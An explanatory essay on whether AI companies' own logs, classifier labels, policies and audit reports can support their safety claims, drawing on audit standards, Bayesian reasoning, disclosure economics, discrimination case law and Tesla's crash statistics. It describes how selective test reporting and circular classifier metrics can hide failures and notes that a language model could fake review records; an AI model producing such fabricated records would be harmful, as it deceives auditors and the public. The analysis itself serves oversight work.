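# When a company's own compliance records count as evidence for its AI safety claims

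## How company records become public safety claims

AI companies mostly support their public safety claims with records from their own operations, such as usage logs, test results, completed checklists and signed policies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. The auditors will work largely from records that the companies made.

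Compliance metadata means the records a company produces about its own operations and controls, such as logs, labels, tickets, timestamps and completed checklists. A safety claim is a public statement that a product, practice or company meets some standard of safety or responsibility. Many people make many choices in turning these records into a safety claim.

Companies keep most of these records for reasons that have little to do with persuading the public. Engineers need logs to find out why a service failed, and the finance department needs them to send bills. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) gives similar reasons for keeping financial records: managers need timely and accurate information to run a business, public companies have a duty to report reliably, and investors need to trust the reports before they invest. *Frontier AI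 Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It lists several benefits to developers, including trust from business customers and government agencies, evidence for use in court, and an edge in procurement. A company that wants any of these has a reason to keep its records in order. But a log designed for billing will contain accounts and volumes, and perhaps nothing about harm.

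### From an event to a claim

Suppose a company's chatbot handles 10 million conversations in a month. In 4,000 of them, a user asks for help writing software that steals passwords, and in 2,000 of those the chatbot helps. Nobody at the company knows about any of these events yet.

The first step is logging the conversation, which can fail. Engineers decide what each entry contains and how long it is kept, but lawyers and large customers also influence these decisions, because some contracts forbid the company to keep the text. Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*, a vendor's restatement of a US government catalogue of security controls, lists what a good entry contains: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of whoever was involved. A separate control covers logging failures. Suppose that a tenth of the chatbot's traffic comes from business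 accounts with no stored text, and that 200 of the 2,000 harmful conversations took place there. The log would then contain only 1,800 of them. It would lack completeness, which means that no relevant event is missing from a set of records, and the surviving entries would not reveal the gap.

A classifier, a model that assigns labels such as "harmful" or "harmless", then checks the conversations. The policy team has defined harm, and an engineering team has chosen the score above which the classifier flags a conversation. A low threshold would give reviewers too many false alarms from novelists and security students, so the team sets it fairly high. The classifier flags 1,200 of the 1,800 harmful conversations and, on an optimistic assumption, no harmless ones. The 600 it misses are labeled "harmless", along with millions of ordinary chats.

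An analyst then turns the labels into a metric by choosing what to count and what to divide by. She counts only the 300 conversations in which the chatbot supplied complete, working code, which is reasonable because an incomplete program can't steal anything. She divides by all 10 million conversations, as the company always has, and gets 0.003%. Someone who knew about all 4,000 requests and all 2,000 helpful answers could divide the answers by the requests and get 50% for the same month.

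When the metric goes into a report, a manager, a lawyer and a communications team choose the figures and how much explanation to print beside them. They move the definition of "harmful" to an endnote, change 0.003% to "fewer than one in 10,000", and stop mentioning the business accounts. An executive then tells a conference that the company has effectively stopped criminals from misusing its chatbot.

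Nobody in this case lied, and the people involved could defend each choice to a colleague. Contracts that protect customers' text are good, and so is sparing reviewers many false alarms. But the audience hears only the sentence on stage, and people at the company or its customers made every choice that led to it from the 2,000 conversations.

Financial auditors working under *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator PCAOB's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, often perform a "walkthrough". The auditor follows a transaction from its origin, through the company's processes and computer systems, to the financial records. She uses the same documents and systems that the staff use, and asks them along the way what the procedures require. For the chatbot, an auditor could pick or plant a conversation about password theft and trace it forward to the published percentage. If she started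 from the 300 and worked backward, she would find 300 genuine conversations and miss the other 1,700.

### Four claims that sound alike

A control is a procedure, such as an access restriction or a review before release, meant to prevent or detect a failure. An executive who says "we have safeguards against misuse" may be making any of four claims about controls, and each needs different evidence.

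| Claim | At the chatbot company | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | The rules forbid help with password theft | The signed and dated policy |
| The company designed a control | A filter should block such requests | The filter's specification, and reasons to think it would catch them |
| The control operated | The filter ran on last month's conversations | The filter's logs, and a fresh run on a sample |
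| The control prevented harm | Thieves stole fewer passwords than they would have without the filter | A comparison with what happens when there is no filter |

A policy is different from a control, since a rule against malware stops nothing until somebody builds something to enforce it. Auditors also formally distinguish a control's design from its operation. To test design, the PCAOB has the auditor ask whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority ran it as prescribed. To test operation, the auditor asks whether the control is running as designed and whether the person performing it has that competence and authority. A filter can pass either test and fail the other. For example, somebody might switch off a well-designed filter over a busy weekend, or a filter might run on every message as designed but use a word list that thieves learned to avoid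 years ago.

The PCAOB also ranks the usual kinds of evidence that a control operated. From weakest to strongest, they are asking the staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking the staff is normally not enough by itself. Compliance metadata falls under inspecting documents, the second-strongest kind. If the filter's log has an entry with a time and a result for each of 9 million conversations, that is decent evidence that the filter ran. The evidence is stronger if an auditor runs a sample of old messages through the filter and gets the same results.

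A log of blocked requests is not yet evidence that the filter prevented any harm, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the filter. A log might list 1,800 blocked requests for password-stealing software. Some could have come from students who would have done nothing with the code, and others from thieves who reworded the request and got an answer in the next conversation, or who went to a different chatbot. The log would contain the same 1,800 entries even if every one of those thieves eventually got the software.

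A year without incidents does not show that the controls work, either. The PCAOB tells auditors to judge the severity of a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error, not by whether an error has occurred. By that reasoning, a company whose filter was off for a month has a serious problem even if no one attempted a theft during that time. The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly has security assessors determine separately whether controls are correctly in place, operate as intended, and produce the desired outcome.

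Proof that a control operated is much stronger evidence about the outcome in financial audit than in AI safety. A financial control is meant to prevent wrong numbers in the accounts, and the auditor can inspect the accounts. The harm that a chatbot's filter is meant to prevent happens on somebody else's computer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the outside auditors in the White House accord are to assess whether the companies' controls are working. A favourable assessment would mainly show that the controls operated, and would leave open how much harm they prevented.

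### What assurance adds

Assurance is a practitioner's conclusion about a claim, meant to raise the confidence of people who did not make the claim. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the usual international reference for assurance on anything other than historical financial statements. It distinguishes the underlying subject (the chatbot's behaviour), the criteria (the benchmarks for measuring it), and the information that results from measuring the subject against the criteria (the 0.003%). In an attestation, the company or a third party does the measuring, and the practitioner reports on whether the result is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring.

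Much then depends on the criteria. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, so if the criteria cover all conversations, the ones missing from the chatbot company's log are a problem for the practitioner. Leaving out the half-finished programs is not a problem, because the company's own criterion covers only complete, working code. A careful practitioner might object to a criterion that narrow. If she accepts it, her report can be accurate without supporting the executive's statement about stopping criminals.

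Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and she gives a positive opinion that the company's statement is right in all material respects. For limited assurance, she does less work, typically with fewer tests or smaller samples, and reports only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement. That wording comes from *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. Neither level provides absolute assurance. Limited assurance also covers a wide range, since the main restrictions are that it must give meaningful comfort, but less than reasonable assurance gives. Readers therefore need the description of the work to judge what a particular limited report is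 worth. The IAASB kept both levels in its standard for sustainability reporting, as its *ISSA 5000 Extracts for Limited Assurance and Reasonable Assurance Engagements* show.

The ICAEW guide also explains why records like the chatbot company's are harder to check than accounts. Companies produce accounts through double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two places and follows rules that auditors know well. But one person may calculate a company's carbon footprint in a spreadsheet. The company may have developed the criteria itself, and the figures may not reconcile with any of its other systems. AI safety metrics look more like the carbon footprint, because a conversation log has no second set of entries that would reveal 200 missing conversations.

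It also matters who does the checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, sorts checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the thing. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a customer or a regulator enforcing consumer protection law. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant's check is still first-party if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. Even third-party assessors have a financial interest in the assessment, though not in the sale, according to slides from NIST.

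Accountants use "attestation" for an outside practitioner's report, but ISO/IEC also use it for a company's statement about itself, so the word alone doesn't mean that an outsider has checked the claim. ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Logs are good evidence for verification, but "our chatbot is safe" is mostly a claim about future use, which calls for validation.

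### Why outsiders have little else

Outsiders can test a company's product without relying on the company's records. Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party assessments of AI use public information and publicly accessible products, and they consider this work valuable but insufficient. Such assessments cannot cover models that the company uses only internally. They seldom reveal the precise conditions under which the company ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Some secrecy is legitimate, since details of a safeguard can help people break it. Developers that give assessors non-public access tend to negotiate each contract individually, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

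Assessors who are given access to a company still rely on its records. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, and the lowest, which they described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, typically lasts a few weeks. Auditors at that level test the model directly but take the company's representations largely at face value. At the next level, they would reproduce a sample of the company's evaluations, read its release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff about how decisions are made in practice. This would catch sloppiness and the publication of only favourable test results. The auditors would still be assuming that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

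## How to tell informative records from circular ones

Anyone who relies on a company's records needs to know how much they are worth as evidence. One way to find out is to ask how probable a record would be if the company's claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is the probability if true divided by the probability if false. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, uses this ratio to update a belief:

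posterior odds = prior odds × P(record | claim true) / P(record | claim false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1. An outsider's prior odds are the odds she gave the claim before she saw the record, and her posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards.

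Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's chatbot is safe, and the company shows them an internal log with no serious incidents. If 95% of safe companies and 90% of unsafe ones could produce such a log, it is only 1.06 times as likely to come from a safe company as from an unsafe one, and should raise their estimate to about 51%. If the company instead passes an outside test that 90% of safe companies and 20% of unsafe ones pass, that result is 4.5 times as likely for a safe company, and should raise their estimate from 50% to about 82%.

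| What she learns | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log is clean | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| The log is not clean | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| The company passes the outside test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| The company fails the outside test | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 11% |

The clean log gives her almost no evidence, but a log with incidents in it would give her some, because fewer companies have one. Her conclusion also depends on her initial confidence. A sceptic who starts at 10% should rise to about 33% after the passed test, but should hardly move after the clean log.

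Nobody knows these percentages for real AI companies, but anyone who cites a log as evidence of safety should be able to describe how an unsafe company's log would differ.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses the same ratio to define good and bad news. It calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the quality of the product, so a neutral signal changes nobody's beliefs. One of its examples of good news is a period without failure in a system whose failure rate is unknown. The more chances the system had to fail, the better the news. If a good filter stops 99% of attempted misuse and a poor one stops 90%, then in a month with five attempts the good filter has a 95% chance of no failures and the poor one has a 59% chance, a ratio of 1.6. With 50 attempts the ratio is about 117, and with no attempts it is exactly 1. These figures assume that the log records every failure.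 If the company notices only the attempts that its filter recognises, a month with no logged failures is neutral however many attempts there were.

### Five reports from one log

Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that one piece wouldn't help predict another for someone who already knew whether the claim was true. If five laboratories test a chatbot with separate methods and each result has a ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 2⁵, or 32. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of about 97% that the claim is true.

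Suppose the company has one log with a ratio of 2 and repeats the log's main figure in a blog post, an investor presentation, a customer questionnaire, a letter to a regulator and a conference talk. Once the log exists, the company will repeat the figure whether or not the chatbot is safe. The first report has the log's ratio of 2, and each of the other four has a ratio of 1. The odds are still 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A reader who treats the five reports as separate findings will be far too confident.

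An auditor's report on the same log adds little if she checks only that the published figure matches the log, since this rules out only copying errors. Her agreement is better evidence if she draws her own sample of conversations and labels them herself, because she could have reached a different answer. Suppose she would agree with the log 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Her agreement would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by a further 1.5, raising them from 2:1 to 3:1.

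### Four sources of circularity

Evidence is circular when it would look much the same whether or not the claim were true, because the company's own definitions, tools or choices produced it. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Records can be circular even if the company is honest and every number is correct.

The simplest way for a company to produce circular evidence is to choose its own definition of the harm. The chatbot company in the previous section counted only complete, working programs for stealing passwords. It would have published the same 0.003% whether its chatbot had also written a hundred nearly finished programs or a hundred thousand. The figure is some evidence about complete programs but none about nearly finished ones, which a thief with modest skills could complete.

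Records are also circular when the same tool enforces a rule and measures compliance with it. Suppose the company blocks every answer that its classifier scores above 0.8, then uses the same classifier and threshold to search for harm among the answers that got through. It will find none, even if the classifier misses 60% of harmful answers. The company would need a different classifier, or people reading a random sample, to find the harmful answers it missed.

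Companies also select what to record and disclose. Suppose a safe model passes any given safety test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 50% of the time. If the company names three tests in advance and its model passes all three, that result is about 5.8 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one (0.73 / 0.125). If the company instead runs 20 tests and publishes three passes, the published results may be identical, but the ratio is almost exactly 1, because even the unsafe model will pass at least three of the 20 more than 99.9% of the time.

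Milgrom shows that selection does less damage when the reader knows about it. In one version of his model, a salesman has many pieces of data about a product, but the buyer can take in only a few, so he shows her the most favourable ones. She expects this, and concludes that everything he left out is no better than the worst item he showed. The same reasoning can be useful when a company reports test scores rather than passes and fails. If a company shows its best three scores out of 20, and the lowest of the three is 91%, a reader can conclude that the other 17 are at most 91%, but only if she knows that there were 20.

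Developers often reserve the right to choose what they publish. Several have a frontier AI framework, a published account of how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, in which the company says it will publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying a model, but that these disclosures "may be redacted or summarized where necessary", for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Those reasons are legitimate, but a reader can't tell whether a particular cut protects a trade secret or hides a poor result.

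Finally, a company may judge itself against its own policy. Suppose the policy requires a senior manager to approve every release, and an auditor finds 12 releases and 12 signatures. Compliance is 100% whether the manager studied the test results each time or signed without opening them. If the approvals become a nuisance, the company can rewrite the policy to cover only "major" releases and still report 100% compliance.

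### What makes a company's own records informative

A company's records can still be good evidence about its own safety. They are stronger evidence when an unsafe company would struggle to produce them.

Outside criteria help because the company cannot adjust them after seeing the results. If a regulator defines a harmful answer, a company can't improve a month of poor figures by deciding that unfinished programs don't count as harmful. Complete reporting also limits the company's ability to select favorable results. If it publishes a numbered list of tests before running them and then reports every result, readers can see most of what selective reporting would hide.

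Records are also more informative when they are hard to fake. Volume alone is weak protection against faking, since a language model can write a year of plausible review notes in an afternoon. Records are harder to fake when someone outside the company holds matching ones. If a company invents 9 million filter runs, its log won't match its cloud provider's bill unless the company really paid for that much computing.

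A test result is hardest to fake when outsiders can rerun the test, which is often impossible for frontier AI. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper about a leading machine-learning conference, describes an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, the more consequential a claim is, the more researchers are expected to disclose their methods and let others rerun their experiments. In frontier AI safety, the reverse is often true. The paper proposes that authors list their safety claims, state the scope of each, and follow one of three tiers of disclosure. This would help with claims in conference papers, but the proposal deliberately excludes companies' decisions to deploy models.

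Penalties for falsehood make records more credible if somebody is likely to discover the falsehood and prove it. Milgrom assumes that his salesman can conceal facts but cannot misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because truth-in-advertising laws would punish him. The salesman might still be vague and say that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, from which a sensible buyer would infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. An AI company that calls its safeguards "industry-leading" runs little risk of a penalty, because the phrase would be hard to prove false. A company that publishes a failure rate of 2% on a named test takes a larger risk, so its claim is more credible.

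A statement against the company's own interest can be very strong evidence. Suppose a developer reports that its filter failed 40% of the time in testing. Perhaps only 30% of developers with such a filter would admit it, but only 1% of those with a good filter would invent the failure. The report is then 30 times as likely to come from a developer whose filter failed that often as from one whose filter is good. The evidence is weaker when the company benefits from the admission. A company may confess to a small fault so that people trust it about a large one, and a warning that its model is dangerously capable also advertises the model's capability.

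### When silence is bad news

Economists have also studied what the outsider should conclude when the company shows her nothing. Sanford Grossman and Milgrom independently argued that she should assume the worst, and that companies will therefore disclose everything.

Suppose ten companies have taken the same safety test, with scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all ten stay silent, customers can only assume that each scored the average, 55. The five companies with scores of 60 or more do better by proving their scores, so they do. Customers then know that the silent companies average 30, which gives those with 40 and 50 a reason to disclose. The remaining three average 20, so the company with 30 discloses, and then the company with 20 does too. Customers can then infer that the last silent company scored 10.

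Milgrom's proof is more general, and short. Let θ be the quality of the product, x what the salesman knows, and r(x) what he reports. He could always reveal x in full, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)]

But a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, whether she receives full reports or vague ones. So if vagueness never lowers her estimate, it can't raise it either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing anything that matters to her. The argument requires a buyer who pays attention, because if she ignored every report, the salesman would have no reason to make an informative one.

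The buyer also has to know that the salesman has something to hide. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He mentions that one could drop this assumption, but doesn't pursue that possibility.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his model, the manager may have no information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the same idea. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is uninformed or has bad news, so only some managers disclose.

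Suppose the example also includes ten companies with the same range of quality that never took the test. Customers can't tell them from companies that took it and withheld their scores. The four companies with scores of 10 to 40 can now hide, because customers estimate every silent company's quality at about 46, the average of the ten untested companies and the four that are hiding. The company with 50 still does better by disclosing, but the company with 40 doesn't. Customers therefore underestimate the untested companies, whose true average is 55. If the only untested company were one of average quality, customers would put the silent companies at about 28, and only the two worst could hide.

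Frontier AI is closer to the version with many untested companies. If a developer publishes no results on whether its model helps people make biological weapons, outsiders often can't tell whether it got a bad result, kept a good one secret for security reasons, or never ran the test. Requiring every developer to run the test, or at least to say whether it did, would make silence much more informative, even if results stayed private.

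Silence does not always indicate low quality, however. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites two field studies. In one, Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In the other, Benjamin Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while restaurants with fairly good ratings disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones. A famous school may feel no need to prove itself, and a well-known AI company might feel the same, so treating all silence as a sign of guilt would sometimes be wrong.

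A company may also disclose that a review took place but not what it found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses this option for reviews in which outside evaluators work inside a developer and report to it privately. Developers may be more willing to take part on these terms, and the public at least knows that the reviews happened. But outsiders don't learn what the evaluators found or whether the developer fixed it, and they may take participation itself as a sign that the developer's practices are adequate. If safe and unsafe developers are about equally willing to host a confidential review, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

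### When judges accept the existence of a policy

Judges have more time, training and legal power to examine a company's evidence than most members of the public. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues studied how judges treat that evidence in employment discrimination cases. After the US civil rights laws of the 1960s, employers created antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, though none of the statutes explicitly required any particular one of these. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of these measures that an employer had not discriminated. The researchers call this process "legal endogeneity", in which ideas about compliance start inside organisations and eventually shape how courts understand the law.

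The evidence is a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a later article from the same project, describes the method in detail. The researchers sorted district and circuit court opinions by date and took every fiftieth. Trained law students then recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. The researchers counted a judge as deferring to one of these if she used it as evidence of nondiscrimination without considering whether it was adequate, called it adequate despite strong evidence in her own opinion that it was not, or accepted it even after acknowledging that it was inadequate.

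In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court faulted a dismissed employee for not using the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The court also failed to question whether the reduction in force was real, although he was the only person to lose his job. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's policy required a woman to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these problems but ruled for the employer, writing that "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do."

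Other judges did look at how an employer had applied its own rule. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), an employer said it had denied a woman a promotion because of its rule against nepotism. The court ruled in her favor. It found that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, and that her promotion would not have broken it.

District court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Each structure to which a judge deferred without examining it was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything, nearly as large as the fall of about 70% associated with a structure the judge had examined and found adequate. Judges deferred to almost twice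 as many structures as they examined and approved.

Some judges may have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues cannot rule this out from written opinions, but they give reasons to doubt that it fully explains the pattern. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held among 450 opinions on employers' requests to win unequal-treatment cases without a trial. The law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee when ruling on these requests.

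The study doesn't show how many of the winning employers had actually discriminated, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for having a policy. But Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many of the most common measures, such as diversity training, did little to improve the position of women and minorities. If employers that discriminate are about as likely to adopt these measures as employers that don't, the measures are almost no evidence of whether an employer discriminates.

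Edelman and colleagues also found that judges deferred most when employees lacked clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent. The people whom an AI system might harm often have little clout against its developer and can't observe most of what the developer does. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem among lawyers and courts that use AI. Many organisations lack good evidence about how well the tools work, so they rely on policies, human review and specialist advice. None of these produces the missing evidence, and even the specialists have no settled body of evidence to draw on.

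### The audit society and the case for formal procedures

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), argues that audits change the organisations they examine. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability. Governments came to rely less on direct control and more on checking organisations' internal control systems, and organisations increasingly formalised their work so that auditors could examine it. An LSE summary of his research describes organisations introducing quantitative performance measures to make themselves "auditable". Power doubts that audits can provide all the assurance people expect of them, and he argues that they impose their own values, often with harmful effects on the organisation.

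The judges Edelman studied put too much faith in procedures that already existed. Power is concerned with an earlier stage, when an organisation decides which procedures and records to have. An AI company that expects an audit may put its effort into whatever leaves a good record. For example, it could require a form for each safety review, and staff could spend an hour filling it in instead of trying to break the model. The auditor would then find better records even though the company had become slightly less safe.

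Procedures can also improve conduct. An engineer who must write down why a model is ready for release may realise that she doesn't have a good reason, and a manager who knows that a signature could appear in court may read the document before signing it. Power himself accepts, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them. In his later account, keeping an audit trail disposes people to go on producing auditable accounts. That habit could make them more careful, or it could improve only their paperwork.

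The evidence from AI companies is mixed. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. Awareness of responsible AI had grown, the work had become more professional, and companies had adopted more guidelines and documentation, but practitioners still often lacked the training and organisational support to do the work well. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, but they also think the expectation of regulation can push companies to build real capacity. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of what practitioners report than of whether their procedures made any product safer.

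The discrimination research offers a more specific reason for optimism. Krieger and colleagues report that one kind of formal structure did increase the number of women and minorities in management. Employers signed agreements with the federal government that set goals and timetables for hiring and promotion. These agreements were paperwork too, but they required employers to hire or promote people by a certain date, and the government could hold employers to account if they didn't.

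## Tesla and Waymo: crash logs as proof of safe driving

Car crashes are easier to count than most harms that AI systems can cause. They leave damaged vehicles, and often a police report and an insurance claim, which outsiders can compare with a company's own records. Tesla and Waymo both use data from their vehicles to claim that their software drives more safely than people do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and its older, simpler Autopilot are driver-assistance systems, so a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel.

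Tesla's executives have made the bolder claims. A Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026) reports that in July 2025 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car on FSD was ten times safer. That November, Elon Musk claimed 85% fewer crashes in a chart he showed shareholders. A year later, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by the blogger Motorhead (2026), the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

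### How Tesla builds the comparison

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. In a minor collision, no such restraint deploys, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. It then divides the number of these collisions by the miles its cars drove with FSD on.

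Tesla calculates the US average by dividing the total miles that all vehicles travelled, from federal highway statistics, by the estimated number of vehicles involved in crashes where a tow truck removed at least one passenger vehicle. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives these figures as 3.3 trillion miles and nearly 5 million collisions, or about one collision every 660,000 miles.

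The federal data don't separate highway driving from other driving the way Tesla does, so Tesla calculates how much safer highways are for its own manually driven cars and applies that proportion to the national average. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions in the same way, using the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own fleet rather than federal data on minor collisions. In November 2025 Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions and seven times fewer minor ones, but the second figure adds little independent evidence to the first.

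Tesla has changed its method several times. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, traced the earlier changes in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (2024). From 2018 Tesla published separate crash rates for driving with Autopilot, for driving without it but with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and for driving with neither. In 2021 it merged the last two groups, and in January 2023 it revised all its past reports to match. It also corrected the counts, saying it had found duplicates and events in which no restraint had deployed.

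The corrections lowered Autopilot's crash rate by an average of 3.6%, but the comparison group's crash rate changed much more. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally published 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, 48.8 with only the active safety features, and 102.2 with neither. The revised figures were 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6 without it. Autopilot had originally looked about twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with the active safety features on, but after the revision it looked 4.7 times as safe as driving one without Autopilot.

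The merged rate should have been close to 48.8, because emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive and few drivers switch such features off. An earlier study found front crash prevention turned on in 93% of the cars it examined at service departments. Goodall could not establish why the merged rate was so high. Tesla may classify safety features in a way it has not explained, or it may have left some crashes and miles out of the merged group.

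In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from its headline figures and began reporting highways separately. Both changes made the figures more informative, since Autopilot is meant for highways, where cars cover many miles with few crashes.

### Which miles, which cars, which crashes

The biggest mistake in Tesla's comparison is that it uses different crash thresholds. Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag or similar restraint deploys, but counts everyone else's when a vehicle is towed, which often happens without an airbag deploying. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former statistician at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. The advantage of Teslas using FSD or Autopilot fell from ten times to about three times. The federal data Tesla used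 already included airbag deployments.

Tesla argues in its defence that, of three federal crash databases, the tow-away sample is the closest in severity to its own major collisions. It also points out that many crashes go unreported to the police, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. This underreporting does bias the comparison against Tesla, but it does not justify ignoring the airbag records within the sample.

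Vehicle age also affects the comparison. According to Carrier Management, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and most carmakers added features such as automatic braking in the intervening years. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the useful comparison is between a Tesla with FSD on and a similar Tesla with it off. In the highway figures Tesla published in November 2025, Teslas traveled 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD on and 5 million with it off, a ratio of 1.8.

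Tesla agrees that the comparison within its own fleet is the most valid one, and says the US average only reinforces it. The European dashboard gives that comparison for North America in 2025, by road type. All the manually driven cars in the comparison have active safety features.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
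|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Manual driving produces almost five times as many major collisions per mile on local roads as on highways, and FSD does more of its driving on highways than manual drivers do. Across all roads combined, FSD has 61% fewer major collisions per mile. A fairer comparison uses the same mix of roads for both. Manual drivers would have had about 753 major collisions on FSD's mix, and FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer. The mix of roads therefore explains only part of the apparent benefit.

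Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust these figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may consider these when deciding whether to use FSD. If a driver switches FSD off in fog and crashes a mile later, both the difficult mile and the crash count as manual driving. Koopman adds that people who pay for FSD may be older and live where the roads are better, and Tesla doesn't adjust for the driver's age either. To explain the whole difference, these factors would have to make manual miles about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same kind of road. Koopman thinks a fair comparison could favor either FSD or manual driving.

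Even a fair comparison would measure the combined safety of the software and the driver supervising it. If the driver brakes in time to avoid hitting a child, they prevent a crash that the software might have caused, but the log still records a safe mile for FSD.

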